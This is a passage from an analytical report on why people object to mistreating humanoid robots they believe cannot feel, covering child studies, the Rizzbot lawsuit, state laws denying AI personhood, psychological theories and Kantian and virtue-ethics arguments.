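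Darling suggests that people may learn empathy with age. This is hard to reconcile with the interviews described earlier, in which older children objected less than younger ones to the mistreatment of robots. Children may learn to control themselves as they grow up but also come to doubt that a robot can be hurt. If so, an adult who leaves a robot alone would be doing so for reasons that have little to do with concern for the robot.

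Children can also be gentle with a machine that protests. IEEE Spectrum describes an informal test by the radio programme Radiolab, in which children held a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a talking toy called a Furby upside down. They were happy to hold the doll that way for a long time, but quickly let the hamster go. They said they knew the Furby was just a toy, but they worried about hurting it.

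Acting angry may also deter abuse. In a later laboratory experiment, children blocked a robot's path less often when it acted furious. Quiet anger and scolding did not have this effect. The display of fury may have frightened the children or made them feel guilty, and fear would not be a sign of moral concern.

Kanda (2023), who worked on both the Seattle and the Osaka studies, writes in *Moral interaction for social robots* that most users have received humanlike social robots well and only some have bullied them.

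### A punch, a headlock and a lawsuit

One recent attack on a humanoid robot has led to a lawsuit. The robot, Rizzbot, jokes with people on the streets of Austin, Texas, and has a large following online. On 16 September 2025, the streamer Darren Jason Watkins Jr., known as IShowSpeed, met it during a livestream. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Rizzbot vs IShowspeed*, Rizzbot teased him, and he punched it less than two minutes into the stream. The owner's lawyer, Joel Levine, says that Watkins also put the robot in a headlock and pinned it down while it tried to stand up.

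Rizzbot's owner, Social Robotics, sued Watkins and two management companies on 8 December. The radio station Talk Radio 960 reports that the company filed the suit in Travis County and wants $1 million. Social Robotics alleges in the complaint that Watkins "intentionally assaulted" the robot, according to Complex's *IShowSpeed Sued for Damaging Rizzbot After Punching Robot Twice*. People normally use "assaulted" for an attack on a person, so the word makes the robot sound like a victim.

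The company is asking for money to cover its own losses. Levine told FOX 7 Austin that these included damage to "physical property", which the company deemed a total loss and would have to replace, along with its programming. They also included missed business, such as appearances with the YouTube star MrBeast and on an NFL programme. These are a plaintiff's claims, and a court could reject them or award much less. Still, the company is using the law after an attack on a humanoid much as a shopkeeper would after somebody wrecked a delivery van.

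Levine also asks what a robot is worth if it has a personality and a social media following. In a property lawsuit, this is a question about the robot's price, not its moral standing. A racehorse that wins races is worth more than other horses, and the extra value goes to its owner. Rizzbot has since returned to work and appeared on Jimmy Fallon's show. If the original robot was a total loss, the current Rizzbot has the same name and character in a new or rebuilt body.

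The police were also still investigating when FOX 7 Austin published its report. Such a case would fit the Texas offence of criminal mischief, which means damaging property without the owner's consent. As in the lawsuit, the wronged party would be the owner.

### Robots that fight for an audience

Some people pay to watch robots get damaged. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* mentions the television show *BattleBots*, in which crowds cheered as machines destroyed each other. Those machines did not look like people, but humanoids now fight too. Since September 2025, the company Robot Entertainment Kombat has staged bouts between remote-controlled humanoids. *The Tech Bros Are Putting Swords on Robots and 'Democratizing MMA'* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the company put a person in the ring with one in September 2026.

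The company's founder, Cix Liv, had explained in August that one robot suddenly stopped because a motor in its head had reached its limit, which triggers an emergency stop. He added that the head is entirely cosmetic, without even cameras, and recommended aiming for the chest. A blow to the head would probably still look like the worst one to a spectator, although the head only makes the robot look human.

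A person could consistently enjoy a robot fight and dislike a video of engineers taunting a robot that does not defend itself, so the fights don't prove that spectators are indifferent to the mistreatment of robots. Boxing fans enjoy punches that would horrify them on a bus, because both boxers have agreed to fight and can hit back. A robot cannot agree to anything, but its owner can, and the robot does hit back in the ring.

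### State laws that deny AI personhood

At least nine American states have a law or bill declaring that AI is not a person, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Its writer, Tony Rost, runs an advocacy organisation and opposes these measures in their present form.

His list needs two corrections. It gives Tennessee's bill as still pending in June 2026, but the law firm Orrick lists it among state AI laws, dated 23 April 2026. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but it does not seem to have become law. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes an act about technology in schools as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI regulation, and reports that the sponsor of the personhood bill hopes to bring back some of his ideas.

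| State | What the measure denies to AI | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Legal personhood | Enacted in 2022 |
| North Dakota | Legal personhood | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Legal personhood | Enacted in 2024, challenged in court |
| Tennessee | Legal personhood and life | Enacted in 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Legal personhood | Passed by the House, apparently not enacted |
| Ohio | Legal personhood and consciousness | Pending |
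| Missouri | Legal personhood and sentience | Listed as pending |
| South Carolina | Legal personhood | Listed as pending |
| Washington | Legal personhood | Listed as pending |

The last three states had finished their regular sessions by the time Rost's article appeared at the end of June, so those bills had probably lapsed.

The states differ in what they deny to machines. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah rule out only legal personhood, which is a matter of status. Tennessee also rules out life. The bill as filed, which the bill-tracking website LegiPlex reproduces, defines life as "the condition that distinguishes animals from inorganic matter", including the capacities for growth and reproduction, but excludes "any type of machine". A machine that grew and reproduced would therefore not count as alive under the bill, even if biologists thought it was. The version that the legislature sent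 to the governor still excludes machines, according to LegiList's summary, *SB 837*.

The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* goes furthest. It would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes under state law and say that they have no consciousness or self-awareness. Ohio's bill is similar. A legislature can decide who may own property or sue because it creates those legal powers, but it can't determine whether a machine feels pain, only tell courts and officials to assume an answer.

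These laws might seem to show that the public firmly denies robots any moral standing, but their sponsors mostly give other reasons:

- In Oklahoma, Cody Maynard said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". But he also told SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that he wanted to stop companies from blaming their accidents on the AI.
- In Ohio, Thaddeus Claggett wants human beings to be liable for any misconduct. His bill would also stop AI systems from marrying, owning property or running companies, as Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* explains. When somebody asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he gave a religious answer, that human beings bear God's image.
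- The Tennessee sponsors point to robots that companies have appointed as chief executives and chatbots that have tried to run for office, in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).
- In Washington, Hunter Abell introduced his bill three months after voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. It would deny legal status to AI along with weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects.

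A legislator who thinks robots might one day suffer could still vote for most of these measures to stop car companies from escaping lawsuits by blaming the car. The Oklahoma vote is therefore poor evidence of what House members think robots are owed, though it is better evidence that politicians see little risk in denying rights to AI. That fits the opposition to such rights in the surveys.

Rost objects that none of the laws expires or requires lawmakers to review it as the science changes, and says that the laws close the question permanently. "Permanently" is too strong, since a legislature can repeal its own laws, but he is right that letting a law stand is easier than repealing it.

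New York has instead restricted what AI may claim about itself. On 28 October 2026, its governor signed a law that bars companion chatbots from producing anything that could lead a child to believe a chatbot "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions", according to Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026). A companion chatbot that told a 12-year-old in New York that it was scared, as Robovie did at the closet door, would probably break this law. If similar rules covered robots, children would hear fewer of the pleas that made participants in several experiments reluctant to hurt or switch off a machine.

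None of these measures, as their sponsors and official summaries describe them, makes cruelty to a robot an offence. They don't rule out such an offence either, and some scholars have proposed one. The law can protect something without treating it as a person, as it does with dogs. Even Missouri's declaration that AI cannot feel would leave room for a ban based on the effect on people, since states also punish those who desecrate graves. In the meantime, the law protects robots mainly as property. This did not stop Watkins, but it gave Social Robotics a reason to sue him. It does not protect a robot from its owner, who can destroy it without damaging anyone else's property.

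## Explanations of how concern and disbelief go together

When somebody wrecks a robot, the law compensates its owner, and many people who find the act ugly would not want the law to do more. Psychologists and philosophers offer at least five explanations of why people object to mistreating something they regard as a machine. Each explanation leads to a unique prediction, so experiments could distinguish between them.

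### Habits that social cues set off

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues asked experienced computer users to take lessons from a computer and then rate how well it had taught them. People gave better ratings when they answered on the same computer than on another computer or on paper, just as many people are kinder about a teacher to her face. The participants insisted that they were not being polite to the computer.

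Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, review experiments of this kind and argue that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly. In their account, a few familiar features trigger a habit, and people don't consider whether it suits a machine. They reject the explanations that people think computers are human or deliberately treat them socially.

One explanation is that a viewer who sees a man shove a robot with two arms and two legs applies the rule against shoving people, whatever she believes about the robot. She can therefore object to the shove and still say that the robot is only a machine.

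Nass and Moon admitted that they could not say exactly when people behave mindlessly. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, try to fill this gap by sorting a machine's features into two groups. The "primary" cues are a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a human or animal shape. Any one of them is enough to make people respond socially. The "secondary" cues, which include size, movement, language and a machine-sounding voice, are weaker and not enough by themselves. Lombard and Xu expect people to respond mindlessly to a device with many strong cues. A car has few cues, and they think a driver who names hers is knowingly attributing human traits to it.

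Lombard and Xu's account fits Shen's finding that children were more concerned for Momo when it had a body. It fits the experiments with pleading robots less well. Lombard and Xu class language as only a secondary cue, yet Nao's plea stopped some people from switching it off, while its chatty manner made no significant difference. They do allow that some kinds of language have more effect than others.

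People's beliefs also seem to matter more than the word "mindless" suggests. In an experiment by Schechtman, all participants typed messages to a computer that gave scripted replies, but some thought they were typing to a person in the next room. Those participants did far more of the things people do to establish a relationship.

Lombard and Xu's version of the theory is hard to refute because almost any reaction to a kicked robot would be compatible with it. They propose that every media technology has some potential to make people respond socially, and they find a "subtle social element" even in a hammer. If a study found that people do not treat machines as they treat humans, Lombard and Xu would answer that people also treat strangers differently from friends.

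The original idea of mindlessness is easier to test, because an unthinking habit should weaken when people stop to think. If viewers spent a minute considering how a robot works before watching somebody kick it, they should object less. Lombard and Xu cite a similar finding that flattery from computers affected analytical people less than intuitive ones. But the children who met Robovie largely kept to their answers through a long interview.

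### A gut response that contradicts a belief

Some visitors to a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon cling to the side, even though they trusted it enough to step onto it. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) calls this state an "alief", which links a representation of a situation, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the walkway, these are a long drop, fear and an urge to get off. For someone watching a robot get kicked over, they might be a person getting hurt, distress and an urge to make it stop.

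An alief is different from a suspicion. Gendler discusses Charles, a character invented by the philosopher Kendall Walton, who shrieks when the green slime in a horror film oozes towards the camera. Charles does not leave the cinema thinking how lucky it was that the slime stayed on the screen. He has not forgotten that he is watching a film either, and if somebody offered him a bet, he would bet that he was safe. Similarly, a viewer who pities a robot but would bet his house that it feels nothing has an alief. A viewer who would hesitate to bet suspects that the robot might feel something. (Nobody knows how to settle such a bet, but people can still say what odds they would accept.)

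Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, argues instead that somebody who sincerely says one thing but often acts as though the opposite were true is in between believing it and not believing it. A man who calls his robot a machine but apologises whenever he bumps into it would only partly believe what he says. If Schwitzgebel is right, many people who say that robots feel nothing are less convinced of it than they sound. Gendler denies that her cases are like this, because the people in them endorse the belief without hesitation. Other critics doubt that alief is a single state, and would explain the same behaviour as the result of a mixture of familiar states, such as perception, desire and imagination.

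Gendler's best evidence that an alief is not a kind of pretending comes from an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. Participants watched the experimenter pour sugar from a shop container into two bottles. They then labeled one bottle "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison", with a skull and crossbones also preceded by "not". They were reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened with sugar from the second bottle. The word "cyanide" and the picture were enough to put them off, although they had no reason to pretend that the sugar contained cyanide, since the bottle was labeled as not containing it.

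This suggests that people might feel sorrier for a robot with a sign reading "This robot does not feel pain" than for the same robot with a sign reading "This robot runs on batteries". The sign about pain brings pain to mind, even though its message is a reason to feel less sorry.

Alief explains pity and hesitation better than it explains condemnation. A frightened visitor does not conclude that the walkway is unsafe, and one viewer of the spider robot similarly felt hurt by treatment they considered morally acceptable. But many other viewers condemned what they saw. To explain their condemnation, Gendler's account would need a further step, such as people taking a strong feeling as evidence that somebody has done wrong.

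### A character played by a machine

*Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) describes three Danes, called Arne, Beth and Carl, meeting Smooth, a robot that serves drinks. The robot gives Beth a glass of water and says "Cheers!" in English. Beth raises her glass and answers "Cheers", although the robot has no arms and could not drink with her. A moment later, she laughs and speaks to her friends in Danish in front of it, which would be rude if Smooth were a person. Meanwhile, Arne has walked round the robot to see what it is carrying, and Carl watches from a distance.

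If social rules applied automatically, all three people should have responded to the greeting, and Beth should have stayed polite. Clark and Fischer think that people see a social robot as a depiction of a character, as they do a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. They distinguish three things that a person can attend to, and people switch easily between them. In the case of a kicked robot, these would be:

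- the raw object, which is a quantity of metal, plastic and motors hitting the floor;
- the depiction, which is the part of the object's appearance and movement that people read as a stumble;
- the character, who is somebody getting hurt.

A viewer can therefore pity the character while knowing that the metal feels nothing and thinking that the owner has the right to sell the machine. People who buy a Kermit puppet do not think they have bought a frog called Kermit. The theory might also explain why so many children objected when aliens sold Robovie but not when a person did. The question about a person's right to sell it may have made them think of the machine, and the alien story may have made them think of the character again.

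It is harder to explain why viewers would blame the man who kicks the robot. Clark and Fischer give Punch and Judy shows as an example of a depiction, and audiences do not blame the puppeteer when Punch beats his wife. Clark and Fischer do point out that an audience watches a puppet show from outside the scene, whereas people interact with a robot from inside it. The man who kicks a robot would then be playing a bully in the story, but people do not usually condemn someone for playing a bully.

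The journal published about thirty commentaries on the article, many of them critical. Bartneck, in *The Dorian Gray Refutation*, argues that the theory is not specific enough to test properly, and that no data yet show how well it predicts behaviour. Another commentary argues that the mind needs no special process for depictions, because more general processes explain the same behaviour. Friedman and Tasimi (2023), in *The second-order problem of other minds*, suggest that people may see robots as real social agents, but lesser than humans.

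Severson's interviews about the robot dinosaur seem to count against the theory, because the children denied that they were pretending. But Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, thinks that people may not know or be able to report whether they are treating a robot as a depiction. If so, the children's denials are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem.

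Kahn and colleagues concede that a subtler kind of pretence is hard to rule out. They imagine a minister who preaches for years about a loving God but privately doubts that God exists. Everything he says and does fits the belief, so nobody can tell from his behaviour that he lacks it. They doubt that people will often treat robots this way.

Researchers could test the theory that people respond to the character a robot plays by giving the same robot different roles, just as an actor might play a murder victim in one film and a murderer in the next. Some viewers would be told that the robot is playing a lost child, and others that it is playing a cruel jailer. Both groups would then watch the same man, unaware of the robot's role, give it the same kick. If the theory is right, viewers should feel much sorrier for the child. The existing evidence is not encouraging, since people hesitated about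 as long before hitting a nameless toy with a history as before hitting one called Frank. However, the toy was a crawling insect, which is not much of a character even with a name.

### Neither living nor not living

Kahn and colleagues suggest that robots like Robovie may be a new kind of thing. They compare asking whether Robovie is alive with asking whether an orange object is red or yellow. The sensible answer is neither, or a bit of both, because orange is a mix of the two but also its own colour. They call a robot that acts by itself, learns and communicates "technologically alive".

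An animal that breathes and eats can usually also perceive and feel, and if it can feel, people have a reason not to hurt it. Robots can seem to have some of these properties without the others. Kahn and colleagues cite a study by Jipson and Gelman (2007) in which 4- and 5-year-olds rarely attributed biological properties to a robot dog but did think it had psychological and perceptual abilities. Someone who sees robots this way cannot simply apply the rules for animals or tools. She has to decide separately whether people may hit a robot, sell it or switch it off, and she can forbid one and allow another.

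Kahn and colleagues call their idea that people see robots as a separate category, neither living nor nonliving, highly speculative. Their main evidence is that 38% of children would not call Robovie either living or not living, but some of those children may just have been unsure. Another 48% said it was not living, which casts doubt on the idea that they saw it as belonging to a separate category. The proposal is therefore weakest at explaining the most puzzling people, who say flatly that a robot is not alive and still object to its abuse. They could still think of robots as a special category of nonliving things, but that is a different proposal.

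If robots form a category of their own, people should have some rules for them that they apply to nothing else. Bartneck and Keijsers's study of the hoax video offers a possible example, since viewers judged the robot's fighting back as more abusive than the same movements by a man. People do not usually call a tool abusive, and they usually let a man defend himself. The proposal also implies that as people get used to robots, they should become surer that robots are different, and stop seeing them as either almost human or mere machines. So far, the difference between age groups suggests the opposite, because 15-year-olds were more likely than younger children to give Robovie low scores on nearly everything.

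### What sort of person kicks a robot

The four explanations so far are about how people see the robot, but people may instead be judging the person who attacks it. In a 2015 article on a person-centred approach to moral judgement, the psychologists Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier argue that people want to know what others are like, and so give a lot of weight to what an act reveals about character. This can matter more to them than the act's consequences or whether it broke a moral rule. For example, a man who tries to trip a blind stranger and misses does less damage than a man who trips over a rug and breaks a vase, but most people would rather have dinner with the man who broke the vase.

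Similarly, a man who laughs as he kicks a robot that looks frightened seems to enjoy the look of fear. Viewers can dislike that enjoyment whether or not the robot is afraid. Yang and colleagues report that one person who watched the Unitree video thought it wrong "to get enjoyment out of harming something that can't harm you back". Other participants made similar remarks about the attackers, as described earlier.

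If people object to abuse because they see it as a sign of cruelty, that explains why they can condemn kicking a robot but accept selling one. It may also explain why the robot's shape matters, since someone who enjoys hitting a thing with a human face may seem more dangerous to humans than someone who enjoys hitting a printer.

Judgment of the attacker's character does not explain why people feel sorry for a robot, or why some of them hesitate when alone with one. A person deciding whether to switch off Nao has no attacker to judge. She might be judging herself, but most of those who spared Nao said they felt sorry for it. The children who objected to shutting Robovie in the closet also talked mostly about its welfare and fairness to it, not about the experimenter's character.

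A good test of whether people are judging the attacker's character would be a case in which the attacker is mistaken. Suppose a man wrongly believes that his vacuum cleaner can feel, and kicks it to make it suffer. The vacuum cleaner has no face or persona and makes no sound of pain, and the person watching knows that it feels nothing. If people judge character, they should still condemn the man strongly. They should also be lenient with an engineer who dislikes kicking a humanlike robot but has to check its balance, even if its fall looks pitiful.

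### Corpses, graves, flags and dolls

People also protect other things that they do not believe are alive. Comparing robots with these older examples is an easy way to test the explanations. A good explanation of concern for robots may also work for some of them, and the cases where it fails show what is special about robots.

A corpse has a human face and shape, the cues that Lombard and Xu consider strongest. It can easily produce an alief because it can look like somebody asleep. It is a person's remains, so it does not depict a person as a puppet does, and people have dealt with corpses for too long to see them as a new kind of thing. The theory that every wrong needs an agent and a patient also covers corpses, because its supporters claim that people see more mind in a corpse that somebody has harmed.

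Many countries ban trade in dead bodies, and most people would be appalled to see one for sale in a shop, even though a corpse is not alive and feels nothing. So when people accept the sale of a robot, their whole reason cannot be that it isn't alive, unless they treat corpses as an exception. A corpse does differ from a robot in that it used to be a person and often has relatives who care about it.

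Social cues cannot explain why people object when somebody smashes a gravestone or burns a flag, because neither object has a face, a voice or a humanlike shape. Clark and Fischer's theory does not cover flags either, because they define a depiction as something that physically resembles what it represents, and a flag does not look like a country.

Flag burning favours the view that people judge what an act expresses. The US Flag Code recommends burning a worn-out flag in a dignified way, and veterans' groups hold ceremonies to do so. When a protester burns a flag in the street, many of the same people are furious. The flag is destroyed in both cases, so they must be reacting to the attitude of the person burning it. Owners of AIBO robot dogs seem to make a similar distinction when they hold a service for a robot before engineers take it apart.

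Respect for a grave or a flag usually involves particular people, such as a family or a nation. A G1 robot has no family and represents no country. But a humanlike robot may stand for human beings in general, so that kicking one for fun would seem to show contempt for people. Concern for robots would then be more like concern for flags than concern for dogs.

Dolls are the closest comparison to humanlike robots, since they are depictions and have humanlike faces, but people are often rough with them. In Radiolab's informal test, children were happy to hold a Barbie upside down for a long time, but not a Furby, which complains. A face and a character were evidently not enough without a reaction, which is a problem for Lombard and Xu's claim that one strong cue, such as a face, is sufficient. Gendler could say that a silent doll does not give children a vivid enough impression of distress.

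Photographs of people can affect adults even though the photographs don't react to anything. According to Gendler, Rozin and his colleagues found that people threw darts less accurately at pictures of people they liked than at neutral faces. The participants knew that a dart in a photograph hurts nobody. Alief explains this result well, whereas a judgement of character does so only if the participants were worried about how they looked to the experimenter.

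### Why people withhold status

Part of the explanation is that people need no special reason to refuse a vote to something they think has no mind. But the AIMS answers about sentient AI showed that they must have other reasons too.

One explanation is that giving robots rights can take something away from people. A person gives up almost nothing by not kicking a robot. But paying a robot wages would cost its owner money, and a right not to be switched off could leave him with a machine he can neither use nor get rid of. If robots could vote, each human vote would count for less. In the survey by Lima and colleagues, protection from cruelty ranked first and the rights to life and to hold assets ranked last, much as this explanation predicts. The explanation also fits the children's answers about aliens. Far more children objected to Robovie's sale in that story, where no people are left on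 Earth to lose anything if Robovie goes free.

The burden that robot rights would place on people does not explain all of the survey's results. Letting robots enter contracts would be little burden to most people, but participants opposed it almost as much as a right to life. A better test would be to ask owners and non-owners of household robots whether such robots should have time off. If the burden matters, owners should be more opposed, even if they are fonder of robots.

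People may also think that rights belong to those who can use them and who have duties in return. Voting, suing and signing a contract are all actions, and a person who signs a contract has to answer for breaking it. Some of the legislators who want to deny AI legal personhood gave a similar reason, fearing that companies would blame their machines and escape liability. In the survey by De Graaf and colleagues, both the optimists and the sceptics were more willing to grant sociopolitical rights if they expected robots to think well.

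In the middle group in that survey, however, support for votes and wages went with expecting robots to feel. Duties also cannot explain why people refuse robots a right to life, since newborn babies have that right but no duties. If agency and duties do matter, people should be more willing to let a robot sign contracts once it can hold money and pay damages, even if they are certain it feels nothing. They already accept this for corporations, and reading about corporations and other nonhuman legal persons made Lima and colleagues' participants less opposed to rights for robots.

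People may also favour their own kind. Lombard and Xu discuss anthropocentrism, the tendency to see the world from a human point of view and to regard humans as the most important beings. They expect anthropocentric people to be less willing to believe that machines can, or should, take on human roles. This may partly explain why De Freitas and colleagues found so little regard for robots that nobody could tell from people.

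"Their own kind" could mean humans or living things in general. To find out which, researchers could ask people whether they would give equal standing to intelligent creatures from another planet that are alive, have feelings and keep their promises. Those who say yes, but would refuse it to robots with the same abilities, are favouring living things over machines, while those who would refuse both are favouring humans.

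An owner might refuse his robot equal rights because he would have to pay it, because he doubts that it could be responsible for anything, and because he puts humans first. He would have to overcome all three reasons to support equal rights, but none of them is a reason to kick the robot, so he can object to cruelty without giving up anything he wants to keep.

### How the explanations compare

For each explanation, the table gives one finding that fits it and one that it does not explain well. The last three rows are about withheld status.

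| Explanation | A finding that fits | A finding that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Habits set off by cues | Children were more concerned for Momo when it had a body | Children stood by their answers about Robovie for most of an hour |
| Alief | Some viewers felt pity that they called irrational | Many viewers also condemned the attackers |
| Depiction of a character | Children objected to Robovie's treatment but let people own it | A toy's name and personality had no more effect than the history of a nameless object |
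| New category | Viewers judged a robot that fought back more harshly than a man who did | Older children more often saw Robovie as a mere thing |
| Judging the abuser | Giving George emotional abilities hardly changed how wrong people thought it was to stab him | People who were alone with Nao felt sorry for it |
| Cost of rights | More children objected to a sale by aliens than to a sale by a person | Adults opposed letting robots enter contracts |
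| Agency and duties | Optimists and sceptics who expected robots to think well were readier to grant them votes and wages | Adults opposed a right to life, which babies have without duties |
| Favouring one's own kind | Most people did not support legal rights even for a sentient AI | Older children lost concern for robots but not for pets |

(The result about pets counts only against favouring humans. It is what we would expect if people favour living things.)

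Several of the explanations can be true at once, because they explain different responses. A face or a cry could set off an alief that causes the pity, while the viewer's opinion of the kicker accounts for the condemnation. This combination covers more of the findings than any single explanation. It also makes the viewer's reaction less puzzling, since neither response requires her to believe that the robot is alive or can feel. It works least well for children like those who met Robovie, many of whom thought that it had feelings and gave that as their reason.

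Clark and Fischer's depiction account, in which people see a robot as a machine that plays a character, is hard to combine with two other explanations. If it is right, people don't need a new category for robots, but one of the commentaries on their article argues that people do put robots in a separate category. Nass and Moon argue that people respond socially because they do not stop to consider what the machine is, whereas Clark and Fischer think people know all along that it is an artefact.

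An experiment could show whether pity and condemnation have separate sources. Researchers would film four versions of a man kicking a humanlike robot. He would either laugh or look reluctant, and the robot would either cry out or stay silent. He would wear headphones in all four, so that viewers could not blame him for ignoring the cries. Viewers would say how sorry they felt for the robot and how wrong they thought the kick was.

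If the cries mainly increased pity and the laughter mainly increased blame, alief would explain the pity and judgements of character would explain the blame. If the cries also made people blame a reluctant man who could not hear them, his character could not explain that blame. Viewers, including those who had just said the robot felt nothing, would then be condemning the kick because of what it seemed to do to the robot.

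## Whether it can be wrong to abuse a thing that feels nothing

Explaining why people condemn robot abuse does not show whether they are right. In many real cases, their condemnation is easy to justify because the abuse damages someone else's property or frightens a child who is watching.

Suppose a man buys a humanlike robot that cries out when hit. He knows it feels nothing, and he beats it for fun, alone at home. Anyone who thinks he has done wrong has to explain why without appealing to the robot's pain, another person's property or an upset onlooker.

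### Kant's dog and Darling's robots

Kant held that people have duties only to beings that can reason and govern their own lives. He accepted that animals feel, but thought they could not reason in this way, so people owed them nothing directly. He still condemned a man who shoots his dog when it gets too old to work. Flattery quotes his reason in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*: "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men."

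Some Kantians reject this view of animals. Korsgaard notes in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights* that Kant called animals "mere means", but she argues that people should regard them as ends in themselves. Writers on robots have mostly preferred Kant's original argument, because it can justify protecting something that has no moral standing.

In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) asked whether robotic companions should have limited legal protection like that in animal abuse laws. She did not claim that the robots could feel. In her IEEE Spectrum summary of the proposal, which has the same title, she instead pointed out that social robots, unlike toasters, are designed to engage us socially.

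Flattery sets out the argument in three steps:

1. If people regularly treat robots that look and act as if they can feel badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat humans badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating such robots badly.

This argument does not clearly show that the man at home does wrong, because one evening's beating may not change him. It also depends entirely on whether beating a robot makes him treat people worse or better. If it relieved his anger and made him gentler with his family afterwards, the same concern for humans would be a reason to let him carry on.

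### Whether cruelty to robots carries over to people

Flattery admits that there is little rigorous evidence for the first step, and he knew of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat humans. Darling writes in BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* that the Kantian argument is good only if there is enough evidence to support it.

The supposed effect begins when a robot's cries make people feel pity or reluctance, even if they know it is a machine. Someone who keeps overriding this feeling gradually loses it, so it no longer restrains him when he is angry with a person.

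There is decent evidence for the first stage, including the pity that some viewers of robot abuse called irrational. Flattery also describes a workshop in which Darling gave groups of people Pleo robot dinosaurs to play with for about 45 minutes. They were uncomfortable and resisted when she later told them to punish the dinosaurs, and everybody refused to destroy them when told to. The workshop was not a controlled experiment, however, and all 25 students in Bartneck and Hu's study damaged their Microbugs when ordered to.

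The second stage is more doubtful, because people can lose a reaction in one setting and keep it in others. Surgeons get used to cutting into bodies, but this does not seem to make them more willing to stab anyone. Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, argues that people separate the two settings because they believe that a dog yelps from pain and that a robot does not. She points out that a child who sees a parent hit a crashed laptop need not conclude that it is all right to hit people.

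Flattery replies that people's moral reactions depend more on what they see and hear than on what they believe. That explains why a man might feel sorry for his robot, but it does not show that ignoring his pity for the robot would lead him to ignore it with people. In the same way, someone who ignores a smoke alarm because it goes off whenever he makes toast may still run when he smells burning.

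#### Violent video games

Researchers have studied violent video games much more than violence towards robots. According to Flattery, the American Psychological Association concluded in 2020 that playing violent games is associated with more aggressive behaviour and with less empathy and helpfulness. Other studies have found no link to aggression. No study has conclusively shown that the games cause violent crime, partly because no ethics board would approve an experiment that exposed people to them for years and then gave those people an opportunity to commit assault.

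Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, describes two camps, each scornful of the other, in the debate over whether violent media make people more violent. One camp, which includes many social psychologists, thinks it obvious that they do. The other, which includes many scholars of games and culture, points to the lack of any visible effect on national rates of violent crime.

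Sweeney goes further and argues that video games may be good for young people. She cites research in which adolescents who played video games, including the most violent games, tended to be closer to their families, have better mental health and use fewer drugs. But when discussing cruelty to animals, she warns that correlation does not prove causation. The same warning applies here, because teenagers from happy homes may be more likely to own a games console.

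It is also unclear whether results about games apply to robots. Kicking a robot is physically much more like kicking a person than pressing a button is. Darling and others think a robot's body makes people respond to it more strongly than to a character on a screen, so hurting it could affect them more. Sweeney answers that hurting a robot would still feel different from hurting a person. In her example, someone who has learned self-defence by fighting a robot has not experienced sweat, blood or warm skin, and is no more emotionally ready to hurt anyone.

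#### Animals, voice assistants and lessons

Flattery thinks cruelty to animals is a better comparison than video games, because animals and robots have bodies. People who abuse animals are more likely than others to be violent towards humans. Darling cites laws in many American states that recognise a link between animal abuse and child abuse. Sweeney objects that a third factor, such as a general tendency towards aggression, may cause both. Flattery accepts that this is probably true of some people, but thinks abusing animals could strengthen the tendency.

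Even if cruelty to animals did make people more violent, cruelty to robots might not. Somebody who torments a cat usually knows it is suffering and gets used to causing real pain. The man at home gets used only to an imitation of it. The children in Osaka who attacked Robovie are more like the person who torments a cat, since half of them thought they were causing it pain or stress. If cruelty to robots does harden people, it is most likely to harden those who think robots can feel, who are not the people this report examines.

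Little of the evidence is about machines that talk. When voice assistants became common, some parents worried that the devices were teaching their children to be rude. Amazon and Google added optional features that encourage children to say "please" and "thank you". Sweeney cites a 2021 study by Hiniker and colleagues suggesting that children did not carry ways of talking they had practised with an artificial agent into their general conversations with people. This is slight evidence against the idea that behaviour towards machines carries over to people, but it concerns habits of speech rather than a readiness to hurt.

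Robot makers have a reason to hope for some carry-over, since, as Sparrow points out, educational robots are useful only if what people learn from them shapes what they do later. But not everything carries over equally well. A child can learn French from a puppet, and also throw it across the room, without becoming unkind.

Researchers could ethically test a mild form of the effect. They could ask half of a group to insult a clumsy robot assistant every day for a month and the other half to correct it politely, then compare how patiently the two halves treat a clumsy human trainee. Until there is good evidence of this kind, the first step of Flattery's argument remains a reasonable but unproven worry.

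Some writers think the mere possibility of harm to people is enough to make abusing a robot wrong. Flattery quotes Susan Leigh Anderson as saying that people must treat robots respectfully "if there is any chance" that doing otherwise could affect how they treat other humans. This can't be right as a general rule, because almost anything could affect how we treat people. A small risk can still be a good reason for the man to leave his robot alone, since he gives up only a few minutes' fun, but it is a much weaker reason to threaten him with prosecution.

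### What cruelty shows about a person

Sparrow offers a different argument because he doubts that the dispute about media violence will end soon. He draws on virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that judges acts by the character they express. Applied to the man at home, the argument is:

1. Cruelty is partly a matter of what a person feels and enjoys, so someone who takes pleasure in apparent suffering shows cruelty.
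2. It is right to criticise an act that shows cruelty, whether or not it hurts anyone.
3. The man enjoys making his robot appear to suffer.
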